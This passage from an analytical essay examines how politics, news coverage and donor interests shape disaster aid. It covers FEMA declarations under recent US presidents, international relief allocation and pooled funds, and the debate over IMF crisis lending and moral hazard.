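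This score mixes a state's competitiveness with its size. Populous states have more electoral votes and more property for a storm to damage, and a count of insured disasters may not fully capture that difference.

Garrett and Sobel also found that, after adjusting for insurance claims and Red Cross spending, a state received about $31 million more from FEMA for each of its House members on a subcommittee overseeing the agency. Senators on such subcommittees made no detectable difference. Multiplying these effects by the number of members gave 44.5% of all FEMA disaster spending, the source of the often-quoted claim that politics explains nearly half of disaster relief.

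That figure is much less certain than it sounds. For members of the House subcommittees that oversaw disaster spending, the estimate was $36.6 million each, with a 95% range of roughly $6 million to $67 million. Another reason for caution is that large states have more House members. Garrett and Sobel tested whether disaster-prone states were more likely to hold these seats and found no sign of it. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a follow-up covering the years after FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, found that the committee effect had disappeared, but states important to the president still received more declarations.

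Reeves, in *Political Disaster* (2011), separated a state's competitiveness from its size. He studied about 900 declarations from 1981 to 2004 and measured competitiveness by the losing candidate's average share of the vote in a state's last three presidential elections. He adjusted for the number of insured disasters, their cost, and lasting differences between states. After 1988, a highly competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year and an uncompetitive one 0.43. Presidents had a reason to favour competitive states, since each declaration in an election year was associated with a gain of over one percentage point in the state's vote.

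Reeves found no such pattern before 1988 and suggests that the Stafford Act, which widened the president's discretion, was at least partly responsible for the change. The evidence for this is weak because his earlier period covers only Ronald Reagan's presidency, so the change of law coincided with a change of president, as Reeves acknowledges. The estimate for those years is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one.

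Other researchers disagree about how much elections matter. In a doctoral dissertation, Williamson (2017) concluded that presidents do not consider a state's electoral value when they grant relief. Kriner and Reeves, in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, found strong evidence that Barack Obama favoured both swing states and his party's core states. Reeves told Harvard Magazine, however, that actual need was the best predictor of a declaration "bar none" and that politics affected marginal cases.

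Neither Garrett and Sobel nor Reeves found that presidents clearly favoured governors of their own party. But both studies counted declarations without knowing how many requests governors had made. If governors in swing states request declarations more often, they will receive more of them even from an impartial president.

### Approval rates since 2025

For years presidents treated the damage indicator almost as a rule. Frank (2026) reports in *It’s three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* that from 2007 until April 2025 they approved every request for public assistance in which FEMA put the cost above the state's threshold. Frank reviewed about 2,500 natural disaster declarations going back to 1981 for Politico's E&E News.

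President Donald Trump broke with this practice on 11 April 2025, when he refused aid to Washington state. FEMA had found $34 million in damage there, well above the $14.5 million threshold. By March 2026 he had refused eight more requests that exceeded the threshold. Six of the nine came from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, two from politically mixed states, and one from Nebraska, where Republicans held all three offices.

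Frank found that Trump had approved 23% of requests from states where Democrats held all three offices and 89% of those from states where Republicans did. The Democratic states waited an average of 80 days for an answer, and the Republican states waited 39. No earlier president since Reagan had approved less than 67% of requests from Democratic states, and Trump had approved 93% of such requests in his first term.

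Two later counts also found a gap, though a smaller one. In April, *Trump again rejects Colorado amid accusations of playing politics with disaster aid* (Associated Press, 2026) reported results from Rumbach, a researcher at the Urban Institute think tank, who compared states by how they had voted in 2024. In July, *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats* (Lieb and Wildeman, 2026) analysed about 65 approvals and more than two dozen denials.

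| Count | How it sorts states | Approved, Republican side | Approved, Democratic side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, March 2026 | Governor and both senators | 89% | 23% |
| Rumbach, April 2026 | 2024 presidential vote | 84% | 42% |
| Lieb and Wildeman, July 2026 | Governor's party | 80% | 60% |
| Lieb and Wildeman, July 2026 | 2024 presidential vote | Over 75% | Under 50% |

Frank's gap is the widest partly because he left out politically mixed states. His Democratic group is also small. Ten denials and a 23% approval rate imply only about 13 requests, of which Trump approved three. *Some communities are enduring unprecedented long waits on federal disaster requests* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) reported that Trump approved requests from Oregon, Washington and Hawaii in April. Adding those three approvals would have raised the rate to 38%.

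The White House denies that politics plays any part. Its spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, said Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than any earlier administration did and "gone are the days of rubber stamping FEMA recommendations". She said federal money should supplement state spending, not replace it. The administration had argued this from the start. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Denies Disaster Aid, Tells States to Do More*, a spokesman for the National Security Council said federal support was for "truly catastrophic disasters" and states needed reserve funds for routine ones.

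### Whether damage or weak requests explain the gap

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Trump approved roughly 70% of all the requests that Lieb and Wildeman counted. If 13 independent requests each had a 70% chance of approval, the probability of three or fewer approvals would be less than one in a thousand. The true probability is higher because Trump sometimes decided several requests together and two or more came from the same state.

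Minor damage does not explain the denials that attracted the most attention either, since FEMA had found heavy damage in eight of the ten cases from Democratic states. Trump twice refused Maryland's request, for example, although the state had $33 million in flood damage against a threshold of $11.7 million. A careless application by the governor is also a poor explanation for these eight cases, because FEMA's own staff help to estimate the damage. Rumbach is more cautious about the roughly 60 requests behind his April figures, telling the Associated Press that some states may have made insufficient cases and that he had not concluded there was clear political bias.

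The administration's explanation that it applies a stricter standard has some support. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, told Frank that she saw a policy of declaring fewer disasters. In April 2025 Trump refused requests from Arkansas and West Virginia as well as Washington, and Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026) reports that FEMA refused household aid to Texas in October 2026. But a stricter standard applied to every state should have lowered the approval rate for Republican states too, and by Frank's count Trump approved 89% of their requests in both of his terms. The rate could have stayed the same under a common standard if Republican governors learned in advance which requests would fail and did not submit them, but then they would have had better access to the administration than Democratic governors. Trump partly reversed his refusal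 of Arkansas's request after the state's Republican governor, his former press secretary, spoke to him by phone.

Some awards also fit poorly with the idea of helping only in catastrophes. In October 2025 Trump announced $2.5 million for Missouri, adding that he had won the state three times. He wrote similar posts about Tennessee and Alaska. Such posts make it harder to accept that politics played no part, though they do not prove that votes decided the outcome, since a politician may claim credit for aid he would have given anyway.

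Other evidence against the administration is weaker than it appears. Frank contrasts the denials with Trump's approval of aid for Oklahoma, where damage exceeded the threshold by less than $40,000. That approval came in March 2025, before the first denial above the threshold, so it may reflect the old practice. Frank also notes that the denials mostly hurt counties that had voted for Trump, and infers that Trump was targeting the states' leaders. But the denials would also have mostly hurt those counties if the disasters had happened to strike rural areas.

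A better comparison is between neighbouring states hit by the same storm. In August 2026 Trump approved aid for Indiana while the storms were still under way. Illinois applied in September for damage from the same weather and was refused in October, even though a Republican congressman had supported its application, according to CBS News' *President Trump denies FEMA help for Illinois after August storms*. However, the two states may have asked for different kinds of help. Indiana's approval came too early to be based on a full damage assessment, which FEMA allows for emergency measures and for obviously severe events.

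FEMA's recommendations would largely settle whether damage or weak requests explain the gap in approvals between Republican and Democratic states. If FEMA advised approval for both parties' states and Trump overruled it mainly for Democrats, neither explanation would hold. On 16 June 2026, seventeen senators, none of them Republican, asked the White House budget office for those recommendations and for any new criteria. Their letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), set a deadline of 9 July. That month Trump refused aid to Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island after a February snowstorm. New York appealed and lost on 2 September. WNYmedia Network's *Gillibrand, Schumer accuse FEMA of politicizing disaster aid* (2026) reported that the state's two senators complained that neither refusal came with a written justification. They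 also cited press reports that Trump had overruled FEMA's regional offices.

Trump's decisions late in the year do not fit neatly with either political punishment or a consistent damage standard. Two floods struck southern Colorado within two weeks. Trump approved public assistance for the first, which had caused $27 million in damage, but refused the whole request for the second, which had caused at least $28 million, according to KSUT's *Trump partially denies Colorado’s requests for aid after historic floods* (2026). A president set on punishing the Democratic-led state would have refused both requests, and a consistent damage standard would not by itself explain why the costlier flood did not qualify.

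### What the damage indicator achieved

The indicator limited presidents' discretion only as long as they chose to follow it. Between 2007 and early 2025, a governor whose state had suffered enough damage could count on public assistance regardless of party, and favouritism could affect only smaller disasters and household aid. Once Trump stopped following the indicator, states could only appeal to the president himself, because federal law bars courts from reviewing these decisions. The indicator never limited how long a president could take to decide. But without its published threshold, nobody could have identified the nine denials as a break with past practice.

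A threshold of this kind also gives states a reason to overstate their losses. In the state of 3 million people, damage of $5.81 million falls just short of the threshold, and the state pays all of it. At $5.83 million, the federal government pays at least 75%, and the state's bill drops to about $1.46 million. Reporting another $20,000 of damage would therefore save the state more than $4 million. A state can also gain by treating two storms as one disaster if neither would reach the threshold alone.

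The same rule can penalise prevention. Suppose a flood wall would reduce the damage from $8 million to $5 million. Without the wall, the state receives aid and pays $2 million. With it, the damage falls below the threshold and the state pays the full $5 million. FEMA's credit for prevention should correct this, but the credit has no fixed amount and the president does not have to accept FEMA's view.

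No one knows how often states exaggerate. Joint inspections make it difficult to invent damage, but repair costs are still open to argument, and Rumbach notes that state and federal officials sometimes disagree. Oklahoma's estimate of $7,532,751 was about 0.5% above its threshold, which could be a coincidence. A proper test would check whether many more estimates fall just above the threshold than just below it. Some evidence suggests that governors choose strategically when to request declarations, which is different from inflating the damage. In *Governors as Opportunists*, Gasper and Reeves (2010) argue that governors take advantage of their state's electoral importance when making these requests.

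In May 2026, a council that Trump appointed proposed changes that would reduce some of these incentives. Lowering the federal share to 50%, which requires an act of Congress, would cut the gain from crossing the threshold in the example to about $2.9 million. The council also wants states to spend a minimum amount each year to qualify for a declaration. This is a form of prequalification, in which a state becomes eligible for help by meeting standards before any emergency.

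Some states have relied heavily on federal money. Texas has budgeted $1.9 billion for emergency response in 2027, of which the state pays only $37 million, or 2%. In September 2026 its emergency management chief, Nim Kidd, who sat on Trump's council, warned legislators that they would have to change how they fund recovery. If Texas now builds up reserves, that would suggest it had saved less because it expected federal aid. By April 2026 Trump had gone more than a year without approving any hazard mitigation grants, which help communities rebuild more safely, although his spokeswoman said he wanted states to invest in resilience before disasters strike.

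## How donor interests and news coverage steer international disaster relief

A government that asks for foreign disaster aid has no published threshold to compare the damage with, unlike an American governor who asks for federal aid. The UN General Assembly resolved in 1991 that emergency aid should follow the principles of humanity, neutrality and impartiality, but each donor decides which disasters to help with and how much to give.

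US rules explicitly required that a disaster response be in the US government's interest. The disaster also had to be more than the community could cope with, and representatives of the victims had to want help. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance (OFDA), generally the first American agency at the scene of a foreign disaster, could act only after the US ambassador or another senior diplomat had declared a disaster. A declaration initially released at most $25,000, or $50,000 after 2002, but it often led to much more. In the 2002 fiscal year, other US agencies spent an average of four dollars for every dollar from OFDA.

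### Television news and American relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later.

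Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pattern holds more widely by studying 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. OFDA provided relief after 19% of them, and the evening news covered roughly one in ten. Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. Coverage may not explain the whole gap, because severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may alert reporters. Adjusting for the numbers killed and affected cut the gap to between 13 and 16 points, but those numbers do not fully measure a disaster's severity.

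Eisensee and Strömberg looked for events unrelated to a disaster that keep it off the news. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the average number of minutes that a broadcast's top three stories took up over the 40 days after a disaster. On the night of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three stories filled an average of 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

This design can identify a causal effect because it is a matter of chance whether a disaster coincides with the Games. Organisers fix the dates years in advance, and the Games don't affect how severe a disaster is. After allowing for season and year, Eisensee and Strömberg found no link between their two measures and the numbers killed or affected. So if OFDA helps fewer countries during the Games, differences in severity are unlikely to be the reason.

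The estimate also assumes that the Olympic Games affect relief only through the news, and not by distracting officials. When Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the four most politically charged summer Games, the effect on relief barely changed. Distraction is a greater concern with news pressure, since a war can both dominate the news and occupy diplomats. They therefore repeated the analysis without the busiest third of each year. The estimated effect of coverage on relief was similar, though less precise. Officials also have no obvious reason to declare more disasters when the news is dull.

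| | Chance of news coverage | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster occurs during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |
| Top three stories take 2.4 minutes longer | −4 points | −3 points |

Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage gives the effect of coverage itself. Using unrounded figures, the result is 0.74 for news pressure and 1.1 for the Olympics. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so the Olympic figure mainly shows how imprecise the estimate is. Using both measures and adjusting for severity, Eisensee and Strömberg found that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 19 points.

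That large effect applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a slow day and ignore on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to receive relief, and many small disasters were certain not to. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 percentage points. If coverage had that effect on the roughly 600 disasters in the news, it would have decided about 100 of OFDA's roughly 990 decisions to help. The true number could be higher if coverage mattered more for those disasters than for the average one. Need also strongly influenced relief. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points, and so did ten times as many people affected.

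Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect of news in deaths. In their estimates, the chance of relief rises with

0.0442 × ln(deaths) − 0.0078 × news pressure.

News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes over the 34-year period. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time must cause 5.6 times as many deaths as one at the quietest, calculated as exp(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442). This is the source of the claim that a disaster at a busy time needs six times as many deaths. A disaster during the Olympics needs about three times as many. The sixfold figure compares the two extremes of the period, but for a more ordinary difference of 2.4 minutes, the same formula gives a factor of about 1.5.

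Television coverage could affect relief because voters demand action, politicians want credit, or officials take the coverage as a sign that the public cares, but Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell which. Scott, Bunce and Wright later interviewed 30 senior policymakers in 16 donor countries and concluded that intense national coverage leads the public, charities and elected officials to press governments for more money, whether or not the crisis merits it (*16-country study shows how news shapes governments' humanitarian aid*, 2021).

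### Which disasters the press covers

The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many as one in Europe.

Relief was much less lopsided than the coverage these ratios describe. OFDA responded to 30% of droughts and 27% of volcanic eruptions. Droughts killed over 20 times as many people on average, so similar response rates may still have been unfair to drought victims. But a drought that television ignored had a reasonable chance of receiving American help.

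Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, found a similar bias in the world's press. They used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much more one country's media wrote about another in the three days after a disaster there. Across 3,769 disasters since 2016, coverage rose by an average of 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. They found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. A three-day window suits earthquakes better than droughts, which have no clear first day, but the pattern held when they widened the window to a week on either side.

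Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people. It also depended on ties between the country where the media were based and the country struck by the disaster. By Fetzer and Garg's estimates, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about the same extra attention in German media as one that kills 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. In Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh get about as much extra attention as 100 in Italy or Mexico. Social connections and genetic similarity mattered most, while colonial and trade links had much weaker effects. Together, these ties and the type, duration and death toll of a disaster explained only 19% of the variation in coverage.

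Fetzer and Garg's main results concern news articles, but *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*, by Dellmuth and Rost, links articles to aid. In UN appeals from 2000 to 2021, donors met a share of the requested funding that was 24 percentage points higher for a crisis with 100,000 news articles a year than for one with 100. That is 8 points for each tenfold increase in articles, if the gain is the same each time. Unlike the Olympics study, this one shows only a correlation, and severe crises may attract both more articles and more money.

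### Allies, oil exporters and former colonies

In *The politics of humanitarian aid*, Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) examined US disaster assistance from 1964 to 1995. They analysed the decision to help separately from the decision about how much to give. The separation matters because award amounts exist only for disasters that officials approved for aid. If officials approve allies' requests even after small disasters, the average award to an ally may be modest despite the favouritism.

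Drury and his co-authors concluded that foreign policy and domestic politics were "the overriding determinant" of this aid. Politics clearly shaped the decision to help and, to some extent, the amount. A press report quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*What determines foreign aid after a disaster?*, 2005) gives some of their figures. US allies were about seven times more likely than other countries to win approval, and each *New York Times* story was associated with over $500,000 in additional relief, after adjusting for the size of the disaster. The *Times* figure is hard to interpret because a newspaper may write more about disasters that are worse in ways the data do not record, a problem Eisensee and Strömberg tried to overcome.

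Eisensee and Strömberg found no evidence that alliances mattered, but they compared each country with itself over time. Their test therefore relied on the few countries whose alliance status changed, such as Iran, a formal US ally until 1979. It could not detect lasting favouritism towards a country that was always an ally.

Research on several donors allows a more direct comparison of recipients' needs and donors' interests. Fink and Redaelli (2009), in *Determinants of International Emergency Aid*, studied how 20 donor governments responded to 449 sudden disasters since 1992. They adjusted for the affected country's income, population and political institutions, among other factors.

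| Difference between disasters | Change in the chance that a donor helps |
|---|---|
| Many more people killed (one standard deviation) | About +20 points |
| Many more people affected (one standard deviation) | +10 to 13 points |
| The country is the donor's former colony | +25 to 30 points |
| The country exports oil | +10 to 15 points |
| The country is 1,000 km further away | −1 to 2 points |
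| The country votes less like the donor at the UN (one standard deviation) | +10 to 12 points |

Here a standard deviation in deaths means almost seven times as many people killed. Former colonial status therefore matters roughly as much as an 11- to 17-fold increase in deaths, and oil exports as much as a threefold or fourfold increase. Among disasters that received aid, former colonies got about five times as much as other countries after comparable events. Even so, need remains one of the strongest predictors of aid for the average donor.

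*Determinants of Food-Aid Provisions to Africa and the Developing World* finds that food aid shipments to Africa from former colonial powers are less responsive to need, measured by cereal production. This is distinct from giving former colonies more aid, since a donor could do that and still favour the worst-hit among them.

Donors differ considerably in which countries they favour. An oil exporter was 24 percentage points more likely than other countries to receive help from the United States, 35 points more likely to receive it from Britain and 39 points from Norway. Fink and Redaelli could not detect this preference in private donations, which makes it less likely that oil exporters simply needed more help. Germany favoured nearby countries, while the United States gave more to distant ones, although they advise caution about the distance results for individual donors.

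Their finding about UN votes seems to contradict the American preference for allies. They suggest that donors use relief to repair weak diplomatic relations because it is cheaper, more visible and more flexible than development aid. After the 2004 tsunami, the United States and Australia were particularly generous to Indonesia, with which both had strained relations. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, said that the aid gave the Muslim world "an opportunity to see American generosity". Both results can be right, because a formal alliance is not the same as voting together and Drury's data come largely from the Cold War. Donors may therefore steer relief towards rivals as well as friends, which makes the steering harder to recognise.

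### Donors that follow one another

A donor's bias can spread if other donors copy its decisions. Fink and Redaelli estimated that help from one more of the five most active donors raises the chance that the United States also helps by 19 percentage points and the chance that Germany does by 34. To separate imitation from a shared response to need, they used the other donors' distance from the disaster as an instrument. The instrument was weak, and they acknowledge that their estimates are probably too high.

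*The Speed of Aid* (Fuchs and Siewers 2025) has better evidence because it records the day on which each donor first promised money. It covers 43 donors and 516 disasters between 2000 and 2022, and compares donors on the same day of the same emergency, so news that reached all of them that day cannot explain the differences between them. Each additional donor that had promised aid in the previous three days raised another donor's daily chance of promising aid by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of less than 1%. If the two donors sold similar exports to the affected country, the increase was as much as 1.2 percentage points.

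This competition occurred mostly after disasters of medium severity. Fuchs and Siewers suggest that very severe disasters attract too much scrutiny for donors to pursue commercial aims, while minor ones offer too little benefit. This fits the American results, where news coverage mattered most for disasters that might or might not have received help. Need seems to determine the response in extreme cases, while donor interests and news coverage have more influence in between. These influences can also bring help sooner, which benefits victims in countries where donors compete but leaves others waiting.

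### Allocation after the aid cuts

Humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025, the third straight annual fall, according to the European Commission. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, attributes the decline mainly to the United States and the European Union. New US commitments from the two main humanitarian accounts fell by 60% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

The UN responded by narrowing its requests. It had asked for $44 billion for 2025, but in June it drew up a "hyper-prioritised" appeal for $29 billion to help 114 million people. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *2026 millions in need will not get aid unless global solidarity revived* reports that the UN planned to reach 135 million of the 239 million people in need in 2026. Comparing the share of each appeal that donors fund has become less informative, because that share rises when the UN asks for less. It also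 depends on whether the original appeal overstated the need.

All the largest recipient countries lost funding in 2025 except Palestine and Myanmar. News coverage might help explain both exceptions. Commbox's *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report* counted an average of 58.5 articles a day about Gaza in the English-language media it sampled, compared with 1.5 about the Democratic Republic of Congo and 0.06 about Chad. Myanmar suffered a major earthquake in March 2025. But both places also had urgent needs, so these exceptions are poor evidence that news coverage steered funding. Ukraine averaged 19.4 articles a day and had the best-funded UN plan of 2025, at six times the funding level of the plan for Honduras.

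Alliances and news coverage alone do not explain where the remaining American money went, either. ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025* forecast that the United States would remain the leading donor in Sudan, South Sudan, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Burkina Faso, and calls this unexpected. Even so, by 24 June 2026 donors had provided only 15.6% of the money requested for Burkina Faso that year, 18.4% for Mali and 15% for Niger, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026*. The cuts clearly reduced aid almost everywhere, but it is much less certain that they also made it more political, because these totals do not adjust for changes in need.

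### Pooled funds

When governments pool their aid, they don't decide individually who receives it. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) collects money from many governments, and UN officials divide it among emergencies. A government that pays into the fund cannot direct its contribution to an ally and gets less credit from the country that receives the aid.

The best evidence that this could reduce steering comes from research on UN aid in general. Dellmuth, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *Humanitarian need drives multilateral disaster aid*, found that UN aid after floods, storms and droughts mainly followed need and was larger where the hazard was more severe. ENN's *Humanitarian needs crucial for UN disaster relief after climate disasters* notes that they did not rule out all influence by powerful donors. Fuchs and Siewers offer indirect support, since the imitation and trade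 competition they found came from aid that one government gave directly to another, not from aid that passed through international bodies and charities.

Dellmuth and Rost say that pooled funds such as CERF largely follow humanitarian principles. They also find that national donors tend to give to countries that have recently received CERF money, even after adjusting for need, conflict, trade and income. Sweden, for example, mentioned CERF's contribution when it announced aid for the 2017 famine in Somalia. If CERF's decisions influence national donors, the fund could direct their money, as well as its own, towards neglected crises. However, CERF may just react sooner to emergencies that other donors would have funded anyway. Rost heads CERF's programme, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

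A more convincing test would use Eisensee and Strömberg's method to check whether CERF grants also become less likely when other events fill the news. Even if news coverage has no such effect, governments still decide how much to give the fund, and they increasingly earmark their contributions to international organisations. Pooling probably reduces steering of the money that UN officials are free to allocate, but not of the rest.

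### Steering and the incentive to prevent

A government's incentive to prevent disaster damage depends on the share of losses it expects donors to cover, and estimates of that share vary widely. According to *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters*, Yang found that aid eventually covered 73% of hurricane damage in developing countries, while David found no increase in aid after climatic disasters. Emergency relief alone must cover a much smaller share than Yang found. Strömberg (2007), in *Natural Disasters, Economic Development, and Humanitarian Aid*, puts direct damage from natural disasters worldwide at around $1 trillion between 1980 and 2004, or about $40 billion a year. Rich countries gave developing ones $3.9 billion in emergency aid in 2002, including aid in response to wars.

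A government deciding whether to build an embankment cannot know if the next flood will coincide with the Olympics, so it can rely only on average news coverage. Alliances and colonial ties last longer, so a government can plan around them. In the earlier embankment example, where donors covered half of an ally's losses and a tenth of a rival's, only the rival built an embankment. Donors would expect to pay a total of $4.8 million across the two countries.

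If a pooled fund covered 30% of losses in both countries, just under the one-third threshold, both would build and expected payments would fall to $1.8 million. At 40%, neither would build, and expected payments would be $7.2 million. Impartial relief is fairer to the rival's flood victims, but if it is generous enough, it can weaken prevention in both countries instead of one.

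## IMF crisis lending and the dispute over moral hazard

Emergency relief after a disaster is mostly a gift, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends. In the earlier embankment example, the country did not build the embankment because donors would cover half of its losses. If the donors had instead lent the same money and collected full repayment with interest, the country would have borne the whole loss, so it would have built the embankment. Much of the dispute about IMF rescues concerns how far this reasoning applies to them.

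A rescue typically begins when a government or its banks owe foreign investors dollars that fall due within months, which they had planned to repay by borrowing again. If investors lose confidence and refuse to renew their loans, even a country that could pay its debts over ten years may default within weeks. The IMF then offers a loan, pays out part of it at once and releases the rest in instalments as the government meets agreed conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit, a practice known as conditionality. The government uses the money to pay its creditors or rebuild its reserves, and repays the IMF later. Economists often express the size of a loan as a percentage of the country's quota, the amount it contributes to the IMF based on the size of its economy.

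Governments and foreign investors may both become careless if they expect IMF help. Debtor moral hazard means that governments take more risks, for example by running larger deficits. Creditor moral hazard means that investors lend too freely because they expect IMF money to repay them. The two can push interest rates in opposite directions, since investors accept lower rates when they expect a rescue but demand higher ones when a careless government makes lending riskier.

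### The case against the rescues of the 1990s

In 1983 the economist Roland Vaubel accused the IMF of causing moral hazard, but the charge became prominent only after the IMF lent Mexico $17.8 billion in 1995, almost seven times its quota. In 1997 the IMF approved $3.9 billion for Thailand, $10 billion for Indonesia and $21 billion for South Korea. The South Korean loan was more than 19 times the country's quota. Gai and Taylor (2004), in *International financial rescues and debtor-country moral hazard*, put the large loan arrangements since the mid-1990s at about 6% of the borrower's GDP, compared with about 1.5% in the early 1980s.

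*Moral Hazard in IMF Loans How Big a Concern?*, a somewhat sceptical essay, summarises the critics' argument. A developing country borrows more than it can repay, the IMF steps in with a giant loan, private creditors are repaid in full, and taxpayers in rich countries bear the cost. In the critics' view, investors then lend even more to risky countries at interest rates that are too low, and governments feel free to run irresponsible policies, so the IMF helps to cause the crises it is meant to prevent.

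Dreher (2004) recounts in *Does the IMF cause moral hazard?* that emerging markets' interest rates fell between 1995 and 1997 while foreign capital poured in, and that critics attributed both to the Mexican rescue. The economist Charles Calomiris thought creditor moral hazard was the more harmful kind because it removed foreign banks' reason to avoid high-risk countries. Urbaczka and Vaubel, in *IMF Subsidies, Cancellations, and Resumptions*, add that the IMF charges too little for its loans. They cite the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, who held that a lender of last resort should lend freely but at a penalty rate. They also repeat the complaint that the IMF does not enforce its conditions.

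Defenders replied that IMF loans were too small to make investors feel safe. Creditors lost money in most of these crises, and the borrowing countries went through deep recessions. Much of the capital that arrived after 1995 was direct investment in businesses, which a rescue protects less than it protects bonds and bank loans. These points limit the critics' case without refuting it, because a rescue that covers only part of a loss still makes a risky loan more attractive.

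### Mussa's theorem

Michael Mussa, the IMF's chief economist in the 1990s, told two colleagues in 1999 that the IMF could not cause moral hazard if countries always repaid their IMF loans. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer (2004) turned his remark into a formal result in *The Mussa Theorem (and other results on IMF induced moral hazard)*. The result mainly assumes that the government chooses its policies for the good of its residents and that the IMF charges an actuarially fair interest rate, meaning one just high enough to cover its expected losses.

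In their model, a country borrows abroad to invest and has to renew its debts before the investment pays off. Private lenders can count on collecting only a limited share of the country's output. If bad news suggests that this share will not cover the debt, they refuse to renew it and instead break up the investment, even though completing it would be worth more. The IMF can collect a larger share, perhaps because it can impose conditions or punish a default more severely. It can therefore lend without expecting a loss in some crises where private lenders cannot. Its loan saves the investment, and the country repays the loan out of the proceeds.

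A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect on prevention. Suppose the investment yields 100 in a good year. In a bad year it yields 60, or nothing if creditors break it up. Careful policy raises the probability p of a good year, at a cost of 62.5 × p². The government does best by setting p equal to the difference in yield between a good and a bad year, divided by 125.

| | No IMF | Fair loan | Loan with a subsidy of 20 |
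|---|---|---|---|
| Country's gain from a good year over a bad one | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Probability of a good year | 80% | 32% | 16% |
| Country's expected income after the cost of care | 40 | 66.4 | 81.6 |
| IMF's expected loss | 0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Total | 40 | 66.4 | 64.8 |

The fair loan makes the government much less careful, yet the country gains 26.4 and nobody loses. Without the IMF, the government spent heavily to avoid a disaster that a loan can now prevent more cheaply. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer compare this to driving faster on a better road. They would call it moral hazard only if someone else bore part of the cost, as with the subsidised loan. With that loan, the country takes even less care and gains another 15.2, but the IMF's members lose 16.8. The country and the members together are still far better off than with no IMF, so a lender that causes some moral hazard may still be worth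 having.

An IMF rescue can also make a government more careful. If good policy can only turn a hopeless year into a bad one, a government without the IMF has no reason to make the effort, because creditors will liquidate the investment either way. A rescue can prevent liquidation in the bad year, which gives the government a reason to adopt good policy.

The theorem undermines the most common test of moral hazard, which looks at spreads. A spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, such as the US Treasury. When the IMF prevents some defaults, lending becomes safer, so spreads fall and more capital flows in even if nobody has become reckless. Even if the Mexican rescue had caused the fall in spreads that followed it, the fall would have been compatible with both the critics' account and Mussa's.

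### Whether the assumptions hold

The assumption that the IMF charges fair interest holds fairly well for middle-income countries. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer report that from 1973 to 2003 the IMF earned about as much on its loans to this group as it would have by lending to industrial countries. It earned about four percentage points a year less on loans to poor countries, mainly because of deliberately low-interest credit and debt relief. They reject the critics' comparison with market interest rates because private lenders face a greater risk of default than the IMF.

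Haldane and Scheibe (2004), in *IMF lending and creditor moral hazard*, object that average returns may understate the subsidy at the height of a crisis, when the country would have to pay far more than a safe rate to borrow more. They also point out that past transfers do not show how lenders and borrowers will behave in future. Their first objection has force if the IMF's own risk rises in a crisis, but a high market rate does not by itself prove a subsidy.

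The assumption that governments serve their residents is much harder to defend. A president might spend foreign loans on favoured businesses and leave taxpayers to repay them. The prospect of IMF help makes this abuse worse if it lets him borrow more, even if the country repays the IMF in full, because the money comes from taxpayers. A government close to default may also gamble on expensive measures to postpone the crisis, since its leaders benefit if the gamble works and the public pays if it fails. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer consider this a critical question that researchers have hardly studied.

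Their proof also assumes that a government can commit to careful policies when it borrows. They acknowledge that when one country's crisis harms others, prevention is already too low, and IMF lending could reduce it further.

### The refusal to rescue Russia

In July 1998 the IMF announced that it would consider another $11.2 billion for Russia. On 17 August Russia defaulted, and the IMF did not bail it out. *Moral Hazard and International Crisis Lending* (Dell'Ariccia, Zettelmeyer and Schnabel, 2002) treated this as a natural experiment. If investors had been counting on rescues, an unexpected refusal should have made them more cautious about every emerging market.

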